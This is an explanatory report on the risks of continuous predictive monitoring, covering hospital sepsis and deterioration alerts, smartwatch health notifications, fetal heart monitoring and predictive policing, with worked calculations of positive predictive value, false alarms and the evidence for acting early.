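# Risks of always-on predictive monitoring that acts before symptoms appear

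## How always-on warning systems work and how they are scored

An always-on warning system is software that repeatedly scores people's risk of a future event and prompts someone, or another system, to act when the risk looks high. The event may be sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a stroke or a shooting. Hospitals run such systems on patients' records, smartwatches run them on signals from the wrist, and some police forces have run them on crime reports. The aim is to act before anything is visibly wrong, which makes the systems hard to judge because there may be no visible sign of a problem when an alert arrives.

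### From data to outcome

On an ordinary hospital ward, nurses record each patient's pulse, blood pressure, temperature and breathing every few hours, and the laboratory adds blood results as they come in. HIT Consultant (2026) reported that researchers at RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, and Rutgers Robert Wood Johnson Medical School set up software in 11 hospitals that uses 31 items from each patient's record to recalculate a deterioration score every 15 minutes. When a score crosses the threshold, the system sends an alert to the phones of the rapid response team, clinicians who go to patients getting worse outside intensive care. They examine the patient and decide whether to increase monitoring, start antibiotics, arrange a move to intensive care or change nothing.

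The system calculates a risk score from patient data and sends an alert when the score crosses a threshold. The alert is meant to prompt a response that improves the patient's outcome. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a system that recalculates the score every 15 minutes may not get new data that often. If nobody has taken a patient's pulse since midnight, the 3 a.m. score uses the midnight pulse.

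Hospitals calculate the score in two main ways. Older scores, such as the Modified Early Warning Score, add up points for each abnormal vital sign. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, point out that these sums reflect the patient's present state but not whether the patient is likely to improve or worsen. For newer scores, developers attach a label (the recorded outcome, such as a cardiac arrest) to each of many past patients' records and fit a model that estimates risk from patterns in the data. The developers of one such system, eCART, used data from more than 250,000 hospital stays.

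A warning system can respond without involving a clinician. Android Authority's *Pixel Watch 5 could become your early warning system with Health Guardian* (2026) describes a Google watch feature that detects sustained drops in blood oxygen and can call emergency services. Because no clinician reviews the score before the call, more depends on the threshold Google's engineers choose.

These systems differ from a one-off medical test in three ways. A test is usually ordered because a patient feels ill or a doctor suspects something, so the people tested are already more likely to have the disease. An always-on system scores everyone on the ward, including the majority who are not about to have the event it predicts. It also scores them repeatedly: at 96 scores a day, a five-day stay produces 480 chances to cross the threshold. Finally, there is often no symptom to check the alert against.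 High blood pressure is the standard example. "You can't feel it for the most part," says Adam Bress, a researcher quoted in the University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026).

### How widely hospitals and watches use them

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Roughly seven in ten used predictive AI, and about the same share used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. Those predictions include sepsis alerts but also scores calculated only once, so the share of hospitals with always-on systems is probably lower. Among the hospitals with predictive AI, 74% got models from the company that supplies their electronic records, so one supplier's design choices can affect many wards. Epic Systems, the market leader, had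 its sepsis model in more than half of US hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, which draws on data from 2020 to 2022.

*National trends in the use of wearables for health management* (Pedroso and Khera, 2026) estimated that 41% of US adults, about 108 million people, used a wearable device in 2024, up from 30% in 2020. Rock Health's *What's your score?*, a December 2025 survey of 8,000 US adults, found that 46% owned one, with about four in ten owning a smartwatch. *Current use of specific wearables and factors that would motivate future use* (Hajek and König, 2026) found that 35% of adults in Germany used a wearable in January 2026, most of them a smartwatch.

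It is less clear how many people wear their devices consistently. Pedroso and Khera put daily use at 18.5%. Rock Health found that 59% of owners wear theirs nearly always, which would be about 27% of all adults. The lower figure is a year older, but it comes from a probability sample, whereas Rock Health surveyed people online and invests in digital health companies.

In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared an Apple Watch feature that checks the optical pulse signal for signs of high blood pressure and notifies the wearer. Wareable, a news site about wearable devices, reports that the feature is available in 170 countries and regions after a launch in seven more. The University of Utah cites estimates of 30 million Apple Watch users in the US and 200 million worldwide. Google followed in September 2026. According to *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension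 and diabetes* (Mehta, 2026), recent Pixel Watches track trends in blood pressure and insulin resistance in the background and summarise them at the end of each month, without needing a cuff reading. Google says in a footnote to *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* that it intends these trends for general wellness, though a buyer who saw only the headline of Mehta's article might take them for a diagnosis.

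### Three bodies of evidence

Watch alerts are too new to have much of a record, so anyone judging them has to rely on evidence from other kinds of early detection. The longest record comes from screening programmes, in which health services test people without symptoms, such as by using mammograms to look for breast cancer. Researchers have run large randomised trials of screening and followed the participants for decades. Those trials are the best evidence on what happens when doctors treat conditions they find early, including ones that would never have caused trouble. They provide little evidence about continuous scoring, because a typical programme tests people only every year or every few years.

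Hospital systems that warn of sepsis and general deterioration score patients continuously. The predicted event comes within hours or days, so researchers can quickly find out whether an alert was right. They can also observe how nurses and doctors respond to the twentieth alert of a shift, which screening trials can't show. People who wear a watch that sends notifications face the same problem of repeated alerts, spread over years.

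Predictive policing uses software to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. This report includes it because the people who respond to the forecast also write the records that later count as the outcome. When more officers are sent to a street, they record more crime there. A milder version of this happens in hospitals, where a doctor who receives a sepsis alert orders more tests and so finds more sepsis. Policing is also an example of early action on people who haven't asked for help and may not want it.

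### Reading the measures off one table

Suppose a hospital tests a warning system on 1,000 patients but hides the alerts from staff, so that their responses can't change who has the event. This practice is called silent running. The numbers below are invented. Each patient appears once, in the row for her highest score during her stay.

| Highest score | Risk the system predicted | Patients | Had the event | Did not | Median lead time |
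|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (above threshold) | 40% | 100 | 30 | 70 | 4 hours |
| Middle | 5% | 300 | 15 | 285 | no alert |
| Low | 1% | 600 | 5 | 595 | no alert |
| All | | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | |

The *base rate* is the share of monitored people who will have the event in a given period. Here it is 50 in 1,000, or 5%, over a hospital stay. It would be lower over a single day.

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the event whom the system flags. Here it flagged 30 of 50, or 60%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the event whom the system doesn't flag, which here is 880 of 950, or 93%. The other 70 are *false alarms*. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the event, which here is 30 of 100, or 30%. A system with 93% specificity can still be wrong in seven out of ten alerts because most of the people it watches don't have the event.

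A nurse who receives an alert needs to know the system's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, but announcements often omit it. McGill University publicised a system that uses a ring, a watch or a shirt to detect the body's inflammatory response to infection before symptoms appear. The researchers gave 55 healthy adults a live flu vaccine and reported close to 90% sensitivity. The announcement doesn't include the PPV, so readers can't tell how often an alert would be right in an ordinary week, when few wearers are getting sick.

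Lowering the alert threshold raises sensitivity but usually reduces specificity and PPV. If the hospital also sent alerts for the middle row, sensitivity would rise to 90% (45 of 50), but specificity would fall to 63% and PPV to 11%. The review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* cites one published sepsis model with 98% specificity and 26% sensitivity, and another with 64% specificity and 90% sensitivity. These are different models tested on different patients, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't show how much changing the threshold would affect either model.

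PPV also depends on the base rate. Japan's medical device regulator, the PMDA, describes the trial behind the Apple Watch's blood pressure alert. Participants wore the watch for 30 days and measured their own blood pressure with a cuff, twice each morning and twice each night. Of 589 people with hypertension, 243 got a notification, a sensitivity of 41%. Specificity was 92%. Of the 343 people who got a notification, 243 had hypertension, so the PPV was 71% in a group where about 30% had the condition.

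Bress and his colleagues then applied the same error rates to the US population. For all eligible adults, the PPV is 69%, HealthDay reported. Among adults under 30, 14% have hypertension without knowing it, and an alert raises the probability to 47%. Among those 60 and over, an alert raises it from 45% to 81%. Without an alert, the probability is still 10% for the younger group and 34% for the older group. The researchers worry that older wearers who get no alert will feel reassured and skip a proper cuff measurement.

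That calculation assumes the same sensitivity and specificity for every age group, which may not be true. The University of Michigan describes a study of Epic's sepsis model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick patients. So a higher base rate helps PPV only if the model still separates cases from non-cases as well as before.

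*AUROC* measures that separation as the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table has 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of a case and a non-case. The case is in a higher row in 35,325 of them and in the same row in 9,350, which count half. The AUROC is therefore 40,000 out of 47,500, or 0.84. Real systems have similar scores. Hadweh and colleagues report 0.85 for eCART in predicting cardiac arrest and transfer to intensive care, against 0.70 for the Modified Early Warning Score.

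AUROC, the number developers most like to quote, is a poor basis for deciding whether to act. If there were ten times as many people without the event, spread across the rows in the same proportions, the AUROC would stay at 0.84, but false alarms would rise from 70 to 700 and the PPV would drop from 30% to 4%.

AUROC also doesn't measure *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In the middle row, the system predicted a 5% risk, or 15 events, and 15 happened. In the low row it predicted 6 and 5 happened. In the high row it predicted 40 and only 30 happened, so the predicted risks are too high where they trigger alerts. Halving every predicted risk would make the risks in the low and middle rows badly wrong, but it wouldn't change the AUROC because the patients would still be ranked in the same order.

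*Lead time* is the time between the alert and the moment the problem would otherwise have been recognised. The median in the table is four hours, so half of the 30 correct alerts gave less than that. Published lead times need careful comparison because researchers count back from different moments. Hadweh and colleagues cite sepsis models with lead times of 4 to 12 hours before clinicians recognised the illness. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* describes a model, developed on 136,478 intensive care admissions, that identified 80% of sepsis cases a median of 3.7 hours before clinical onset. Researchers usually work out the time of onset afterwards from the record, and staff may have noticed the illness before that time or well after it.

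### Four ways a warning can fail

None of these measures shows whether an alert helped anyone. An alert counts as correct in PPV whenever the event follows, so the 30 correct alerts in the table may have helped no one.

The most obvious failure is a false alarm, when the system predicts an event that was never going to happen. The patient loses sleep, has a blood test or takes a course of antibiotics unnecessarily. False alarms become hard to count once staff act on alerts. If staff treat a patient for predicted sepsis and she stays well, the record doesn't show whether they prevented it or she was never going to have it. This is a good reason to count false alarms during silent running, when the system records alerts without showing them to staff.

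A warning can also be correct but unnecessary. The inflammation in the McGill study was real, but the university notes that such inflammation often resolves on its own, and some participants who had it never developed noticeable symptoms. Doctors call it overdiagnosis when a test correctly detects a condition that would never have harmed the person. Overdiagnosis is harder to spot than a false alarm because the test result was right and the patient usually believes the treatment worked.

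A warning can also be correct but come too late to help. If a doctor has already examined a patient, suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, an alert ten minutes later adds nothing to the patient's care. The alert still counts towards sensitivity in any evaluation that checks only whether it preceded the official time of onset.

Finally, even when a warning is correct and timely, the response to it may cause harm. Fluids given quickly for sepsis can overload a weak heart. With watches, the harm may come from the wearer's own reaction. USC's *An Apple (Watch) a Day* cites a 2020 case study of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in which notifications led to repeated and unproductive visits to emergency rooms, urgent care and doctors' offices. Apple advises people who get a blood pressure alert to mention it at their next annual check-up, but USC doubts that worried people will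 wait that long.

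## Deciding whether acting early can help

Before measuring a warning system's accuracy, evaluators should write down the event it predicts, the action an alert will trigger, and the evidence that this action works better early than late. The evidence is the hardest of these to provide, because an effective treatment doesn't necessarily work better when started sooner, and a study that tests only whether the treatment works can't show whether starting sooner helps.

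It is impossible to judge whether acting early can help unless the action is specified. The rapid response teams at RWJBarnabas can respond to an alert in several ways, and each needs its own evidence. Police officers who learn that a man is at high risk of being shot could offer him help, watch him or search him, and evidence that offering help prevents shootings would not justify searching him.

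### Wilson and Jungner's criteria

Health services faced this problem long before they had risk scores. In 1968 the World Health Organization published ten criteria, by J. M. G. Wilson and G. Jungner, for deciding whether to look for a disease in people who haven't reported symptoms. *ISNS General Guidelines for Neonatal Bloodspot Screening 2025* (2025) confirms that newborn screening programmes still use them as their framework. *Neonatal and carrier screening for rare diseases* explains that screening should do more good than harm because, unlike in ordinary care, nobody asked for the test. That applies at least as strongly to software that calculates a risk score for everyone on a ward.

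Wilson and Jungner wrote mainly about adult diseases and meant others to adapt their list, according to *Screening criteria*, though many health systems treat it as fixed. Most of the list applies to continuous monitoring, with some changes.

| Criterion (shortened) | For an always-on system |
|---|---|
| 1. The condition is an important health problem | Carries over |
| 2. Patients with recognised disease have an accepted treatment | Too weak: the treatment must work better at the time of the alert than at the time staff would otherwise have noticed |
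| 3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Carries over, but must hold at 3 a.m. on a Sunday |
| 4. The disease has a recognisable latent or early stage | Carries over, if the stage lasts long enough for someone to act |
| 5. There is a suitable test | Needs changing: judge all the scores over a stay or a year, not a single score |
| 6. The population finds the test acceptable | Needs changing: people seldom choose to be scored, so turning up is not consent |
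| 7. Doctors understand how the condition develops | Carries over |
| 8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | Carries over, and staff need it before the first alert |
| 9. The cost is in proportion to spending on medical care as a whole | Needs changing: count the attention that alerts take from other patients |
| 10. Case-finding continues and is not a one-off project | Software does this by default; the owner needs a rule for when to stop |

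The second criterion needs the biggest change because it concerns patients whose disease a doctor has already recognised, and an always-on system flags people before that point. The seventh is easy to mark as met too quickly, as overdiagnosis in cancer screening and heart-rhythm monitoring shows.

### Fetal monitoring in labour

Hospitals have already tried acting early on readings from an always-on monitor, the cardiotocograph, which records a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions during labour. Midwives and doctors watch the trace for patterns suggesting that the baby is short of oxygen, and if they are worried enough, they deliver the baby quickly, often by caesarean. The reasoning was sensible, because lack of oxygen can kill a baby or damage its brain, and a quick delivery ends the shortage.

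Hospitals began using fetal heart monitors in the 1960s, before randomised trials had tested them. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of fetal scalp blood lactate measurement* cites an audit at one Melbourne hospital in which 71% of women in labour had continuous monitoring. According to the same paper, about 15% of monitored labours show a worrying heart rate pattern.

When researchers did run trials, they compared continuous monitoring with a midwife listening at intervals. *Need for more evidence in the prevention and management of perinatal asphyxia* quotes a Cochrane review of pooled trial results, which found that continuous monitoring halved the rate of seizures in newborns (nine trials, 32,386 women). Caesareans rose by 63%. For deaths around the time of birth, the relative risk was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.23), so the true effect could plausibly be anything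 from a 41% fall to a 23% rise.

The trials did not show a reduction in cerebral palsy, the lasting disability that doctors most hoped to prevent. *Reducing stillbirths* quotes an earlier edition of the Cochrane review, in which the relative risk was 1.74 (0.97 to 3.11) across two trials with 13,252 women. Even the favourable end of that interval is only a 3% reduction, though the result isn't firm evidence of harm.

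Karin Nelson and colleagues had shown in 1996 why a large benefit was unlikely. They reviewed the traces of 78 California children of normal birth weight who had cerebral palsy. In 21 of them (27%), the trace had shown repeated late dips in heart rate or unusually little variation. Those 21 children were only 0.19% of all the babies of normal birth weight with such traces. A doctor who operated whenever such a trace appeared would perform about 500 caesareans for each child who went on to have cerebral palsy, and some of those children may have been injured before labour began.

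Defenders of monitoring have two good replies. First, halving seizures is a real effect on sick babies. Frasch, Boylan and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on a later trial, accept this effect but describe the seizures' long-term consequences as largely unknown. Second, deaths are too rare for the trials to have settled whether monitoring prevents them. The later trial recorded 13 deaths among 46,614 babies, and researchers would need more than 300,000 births to have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of that rate. The trials therefore haven't ruled out a benefit that many parents would want, while mothers are having the extra operations now.

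*Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2017) tested whether babies would do better if software helped staff read the heart rate trace, in case staff were misreading it. The trial included 46,042 women at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland, all of whom had continuous monitoring. For a randomly chosen half, software also read the trace and showed staff a blue, yellow or red alert depending on how abnormal it was, without advising them what to do. In both groups, 0.7% of babies had a poor outcome (172 with the software and 171 without). The children's development at age two did not differ between the groups.

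The software sent at least one blue alert for about 97% of the women, a yellow alert for 74% and a red alert for 11%. Even if every poor outcome had followed a red alert, only about 7% of the labours with a red alert would have had a poor outcome. An expert who checked 473 of the red alerts judged 58% to be valid concerns about the baby. In another 27%, the sensor had picked up the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's.

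Better detection might not have helped. Reviewers examined 71 babies who had a bad outcome and signs of oxygen shortage in their blood. They judged that poor care had probably affected the outcome in 27 of them, split almost evenly between the groups. Most of the preventable failures seemed to come from staff making the wrong decision after they had recognised the abnormal trace, which an alert can't fix.

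*Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* disputes the INFANT trial's result because the same staff looked after both groups, so they may have learned from the software and become better at reading traces in the group without it. Brocklehurst and colleagues had foreseen this, but thought some clinicians were poor at spotting patterns and would need the software's help however much they learned. The objection has some force, but it doesn't explain why some staff spotted the problem and then chose badly. INFANT's result is also not isolated. *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* covers three randomised trials of computer-read traces, none of which improved babies' outcomes. All three systems largely copied the guidelines that staff already followed, so each more or less provided a second reading by the same rules. Newer software that finds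 patterns people can't see might do better, but somebody would have to show that in a trial.

### Antibiotics for sepsis

Sepsis looks like a better candidate, because antibiotics clearly save people with severe bacterial infections. The value of a warning system depends on how much it helps to start them a few hours earlier.

*The Timing of Early Antibiotics and Hospital Mortality in Sepsis* (Liu, Fielding-Singh and colleagues, 2017) covers 35,000 patients at 21 emergency departments in Northern California. Among those with septic shock, whose circulation is failing, each hour of delay in giving antibiotics was associated with a death rate 1.8 percentage points higher. The increase was 0.4 points for severe sepsis and 0.3 for milder sepsis.

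Much of that difference arises because patients in shock were already more likely to die. Of the patients in shock, 26% died, compared with 3.9% of those with milder sepsis. Across all patients, an hour's delay raised the odds of death by 9%, which would add about 1.7 percentage points to the first death rate and 0.3 to the second. There is probably also a medical reason, since patients with milder illness are less certain to have a bacterial infection, and antibiotics don't help patients without one.

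These studies are observational, which is a serious weakness here because doctors don't choose at random whom to treat first. In *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality*, Pak, Young and colleagues (2023) analysed records of 104,248 adults with suspected infection. The size and even the direction of the estimated effect of delaying antibiotics on deaths changed with the method of analysis. In their most careful analysis, each hour of delay was still associated with more deaths in septic shock, but in sepsis without shock, only delays of more than six hours were.

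The latest evidence mostly agrees. HealthDay's *NEWS2 scores can ID patients with suspected sepsis needing timely treatment* (2026) describes a study of 71,593 patients by Chanu Rhee and colleagues. Among patients in shock, each hour of delay in treatment was associated with a death rate 1.5 percentage points higher. The researchers also scored patients by adding laboratory results to NEWS2, which sums points for abnormal vital signs. At scores of 7 or more, each hour of delay was associated with an increase of 0.5 percentage points, and most of those patients weren't in shock. Below 7, they found no association. The best argument here for a sepsis alert is therefore that a simple score can identify, before shock, some patients who need fast treatment.

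A large Michigan study seems to point the other way, but it compared different delays in patients with normal and low blood pressure. *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis* (Conlon, Seelye and colleagues, 2026) followed 29,647 patients at 67 hospitals. Among those with normal blood pressure, 15.2% of the promptly treated died within 30 days, against 17.3% of the rest. Among those with low blood pressure, the difference was under one percentage point and could have been chance. The late group with normal blood pressure waited a median of 7.8 hours, which fits Pak and colleagues' six-hour mark, but the late group with low blood pressure waited only 4.5 hours. When the researchers treated time as continuous, deaths rose faster over the first six hours among patients with low blood pressure. The study also included only patients whose records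 later confirmed an infection and failing organs, and a nurse who has just received an alert doesn't know whether her patient is one of them.

The results of smaller studies conflict. *Time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis and septic shock*, which covers 3,035 patients, reports that treatment within an hour was associated with 22% lower odds of death. *Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis*, which covers 2,215 patients, reports no effect from each hour of delay, even for patients in shock.

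Randomised trials would be more convincing, but there are few. *Towards Understanding the Effective Use of Antibiotics for Sepsis* (Schinkel, Paranjape and colleagues, 2021) notes that PHANTASi, a trial in which ambulance crews gave antibiotics before patients reached hospital, found no significant reduction in deaths. Treatment began about 96 minutes sooner. In a second trial, with 872 patients, emergency departments gave antibiotics 73 minutes sooner, but the results were too uncertain to show whether this affected deaths. Neither trial is decisive, because most of the patients weren't in shock and the time gained was short, although many ward alerts would gain about as little time.

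In the current international guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) recommend antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour, for anyone who may be in septic shock or probably has sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and the patient isn't in shock, they suggest investigating quickly and treating within three hours if the concern remains. If infection is unlikely, they suggest holding off on antibiotics and watching the patient. They rate the evidence for all these recommendations as very low certainty, and doubt that the large trials needed to improve it will be feasible. Prescott was less guarded in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation antibiotic stewardship*, saying that the faster the diagnosis and treatment, "the better patients do, period."

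A patient with an alert and no symptoms will usually fall into the guideline's lower categories, where the case for speed is weakest. Liu and colleagues measured delay from arrival at the emergency department, and most patients had antibiotics within about three hours. But an alert on a ward is supposed to gain time before anyone suspects infection. Studies of delay after arrival can't show whether treatment at that stage would prevent shock altogether, a far larger benefit than 0.3 points an hour, or do nothing.

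Unnecessary antibiotics also cause harm. According to Prescott and colleagues, 10–30% of patients whom doctors initially treat for sepsis turn out not to have a bacterial infection. Those patients risk side effects and damage to their gut bacteria for no benefit, and the extra use breeds resistant bacteria that harm other people. Hurrying makes unnecessary treatment more likely because doctors have less time to consider other diagnoses. Liu and colleagues note that earlier schemes to enforce antibiotic deadlines for pneumonia met objections, including concerns about overuse, and were later dropped.

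In the invented hospital from the previous section, 30 of the 100 alerts were correct. Suppose the event was sepsis, staff gave antibiotics after every alert, and each correct alert led to treatment four hours earlier, with each hour lowering the risk of death by 0.4 percentage points. Staff would prevent about half a death and treat 70 people who were never going to have sepsis. At the rate for septic shock, they would prevent about two deaths. If only delays beyond six hours matter, they might prevent none. Having the nurse examine the patient and take blood first would spare many of the 70 from unnecessary antibiotics, but it would delay treatment for those who needed it.

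### Questions to ask before measuring accuracy

A system that fails any of these isn't ready for an accuracy study, however good its AUROC.

1. What exactly is the event, and would two people reading the same record agree that it had happened?
2. What will the person who gets the alert do that they wouldn't have done anyway?
3. Does that action work better at the time of the alert than at the time of ordinary recognition? The best evidence is a randomised trial in people as mildly ill as those the system will flag.
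4. How many hours or days must the alert gain to make a difference, and can staff act within that time at night?
5. Is late recognition really the problem? If staff already notice and then respond badly, the money should go on the response.
6. What does the action do to someone who didn't need it, and to other people?

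## Counting the false alarms

Even where early action helps, staff have to respond to false alarms. The number of false alarms depends on how accurate the model is and how rare the event is.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which would be very good for a sepsis model. It monitors 10,000 people, 100 of whom (1%) will have the event. It flags 90 of those 100, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. Only 90 of the 585 alerts are correct, so the PPV is 15%. In general:

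PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The same system gives very different results at other base rates.

| Base rate | People with the event | Correct alerts | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

As the event gets rarer, correct alerts fall tenfold from row to row, but false alarms hardly change because nearly everyone is free of the event in every row. For half the alerts in the bottom row to be correct, the system could send only nine false alarms to the 9,990 people without the event, a specificity of 99.9%. Perfect sensitivity would add only one correct alert in that row.

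The same calculation is quicker with odds. Dividing sensitivity by the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much an alert multiplies the odds of the event. Here it is 90 ÷ 5, or 18. A base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so an alert raises the odds to 18 to 99, a probability of 15%, as before.

### Epic's sepsis model

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They used a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

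| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sepsis prediction tool had a positive predictive value of 12% (843 of 6,971) and a sensitivity of 33% (843 of 2,552). Its specificity was 83%, so an alert nearly doubled a patient's odds of having sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

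Epic's first objection was that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants many patients flagged, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model, according to a company statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have lowered the model's sensitivity, which was already only 33%. Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, which is one for every 38 patients flagged.

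The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, while the researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that billing codes were too imprecise. A year later, Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) quoted Epic as saying that sepsis "doesn't have a single, universally accepted definition". The second version of Epic's model uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection with failing organs.

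Epic was right that the definition of sepsis matters. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 patient visits at nine hospitals run by Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US. At thresholds that balanced sensitivity against specificity, the PPV was 11.4% under Sepsis-3, 6.8% under a definition based on Medicare's and 5.9% under the CDC's. Most alerts were false under all three definitions, and the PPV never passed 50% even at thresholds that few patients reached.

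The second version is still clearly better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the second version on its own past patients. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the second version's PPV ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. Staff would see roughly half as many false alarms for each case caught.

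At Michigan, specificity was 83%, the same as in 2021, but sensitivity was 60%, up from 33%. The PPV barely changed, at 13%, because sepsis was less common among the visits counted (4.1%, down from 6.6%). The comparison is rough because the definitions differ, and the 60% is generous. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers sensitivity to about 42%.

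*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version silently, without local tuning, at three hospitals around Boston. Sepsis occurred in 7.0% of patients over 69 and 0.7% of those under 34, yet the PPV was lower in the older group (14% against 23%). Specificity was also lower in the older group (68% against 99%), presumably because many older patients have abnormal readings for other reasons.

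The 2021 figures are for a model that Epic has since replaced with a new version. Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025 the new version was running at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### What repeated scoring adds

An always-on system can raise a false alarm every time it calculates a score. Suppose a watch has a 0.1% chance each day of sending a healthy wearer a false alarm. If the days are independent, the chance of a whole year without one is 0.999^365, or 69%, so 31% of healthy wearers get at least one false alarm in a year. After five years, 84% have had at least one. For only 1% of healthy wearers to get a false alarm in a year, the daily chance would have to be about 1 in 36,000.

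A wearer's false alarms are not independent from day to day, because the watch measures the same heart on the same wrist. Someone with frequent harmless extra beats may set it off repeatedly, while most people never do. In the extreme case, the same 0.1% of wearers would get a false alarm every day and everyone else would get none, though the average would still be 0.365 per wearer per year. When readings tend to be similar from one day to the next, the share of wearers who get at least one false alarm a year is between 0.1% and 31%.

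In Wong and colleagues' Michigan data, scores from the same patient were far from independent. Epic's model produced a score every 15 minutes, and the median patient had 93. Among scores for patients who didn't develop sepsis, about 4% were above the threshold. If scores were independent, a patient with 93 would have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm, and a patient with 19 would have a 54% chance. Only 17% of patients without sepsis actually had one.

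So correlation means that most patients never set off the system, but those who do tend to do so repeatedly. How much work this creates depends on how staff respond. If an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of her stay, each patient counts once, and Wong and colleagues found that staff would check 4 to 8 alerts for each correct one. If staff examine the patient at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next 12 hours, they would check 21 to 35. At the Boston hospitals, Tuttle and colleagues counted 6 false alarms for each correct alert when they scored each stay once, and 24 when they scored every prediction. Buyers should ask suppliers which count they are quoting.

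### Notifications from watches

Watches that screen for atrial fibrillation send few notifications. Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025), in *What’s the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, review three studies covering more than a million wearers. In the Apple Heart Study, 0.5% of 419,297 people got a notification over a median of four months. Even if every notification had been false, only about 1 in 24,000 wearers would have had a false alarm on a given day. The share notified was 1.0% in a Fitbit study and 0.23% in a Huawei study.

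It is harder to say how many of these notifications were correct. The Apple and Fitbit researchers offered each person who was notified a patch that records the heart's electrical signal as an electrocardiogram (ECG) for seven days. Only about a fifth returned a patch, and about a third of those patches showed atrial fibrillation. The other two thirds weren't necessarily false alarms, because atrial fibrillation comes and goes and may have stopped before the patch went on. The people who returned patches may also have differed from those who didn't.

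False alarms can accumulate much faster with other devices. In *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts*, 3,820 people in Japan with high blood pressure used a home ECG monitor for three months. The device reported possible atrial fibrillation at least once in 1,700 of them, and doctors who read the traces confirmed it in 220, or 13% of those alerted. About 41% of the people without confirmed atrial fibrillation had at least one alert. If each person had taken one recording a day, and the recordings were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.6% per recording would have produced that 41%.

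Apple's blood pressure alert has a much higher PPV, 69% across eligible US adults, mainly because hypertension is so common. AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* gives its likelihood ratio as 5.35, so an equally accurate alert for a condition with a 1% base rate would be right about 5% of the time. For wearers under 30, ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance* reports a 47% chance that an alert is correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 56%, so it isn't clear whether an alert at that age is more likely to be right or wrong.

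People with slightly raised blood pressure, still below the cut-off for hypertension, got a disproportionate share of the false alarms. According to the clearance data on Innolitics, specificity was 95.3% among people with normal blood pressure but 92.3% among everyone below the cut-off. A doctor might still want to see some of the people with slightly raised pressure.

Those figures cover one 30-day period, and the watch starts a new one as soon as the last ends. If the periods were independent, 62% of wearers without hypertension would get at least one false alarm within 12 periods. The true figure is probably well below that, since the watch measures much the same pulse each month, but it can't be lower than the single-period figure of 8% if the error rate stays the same.

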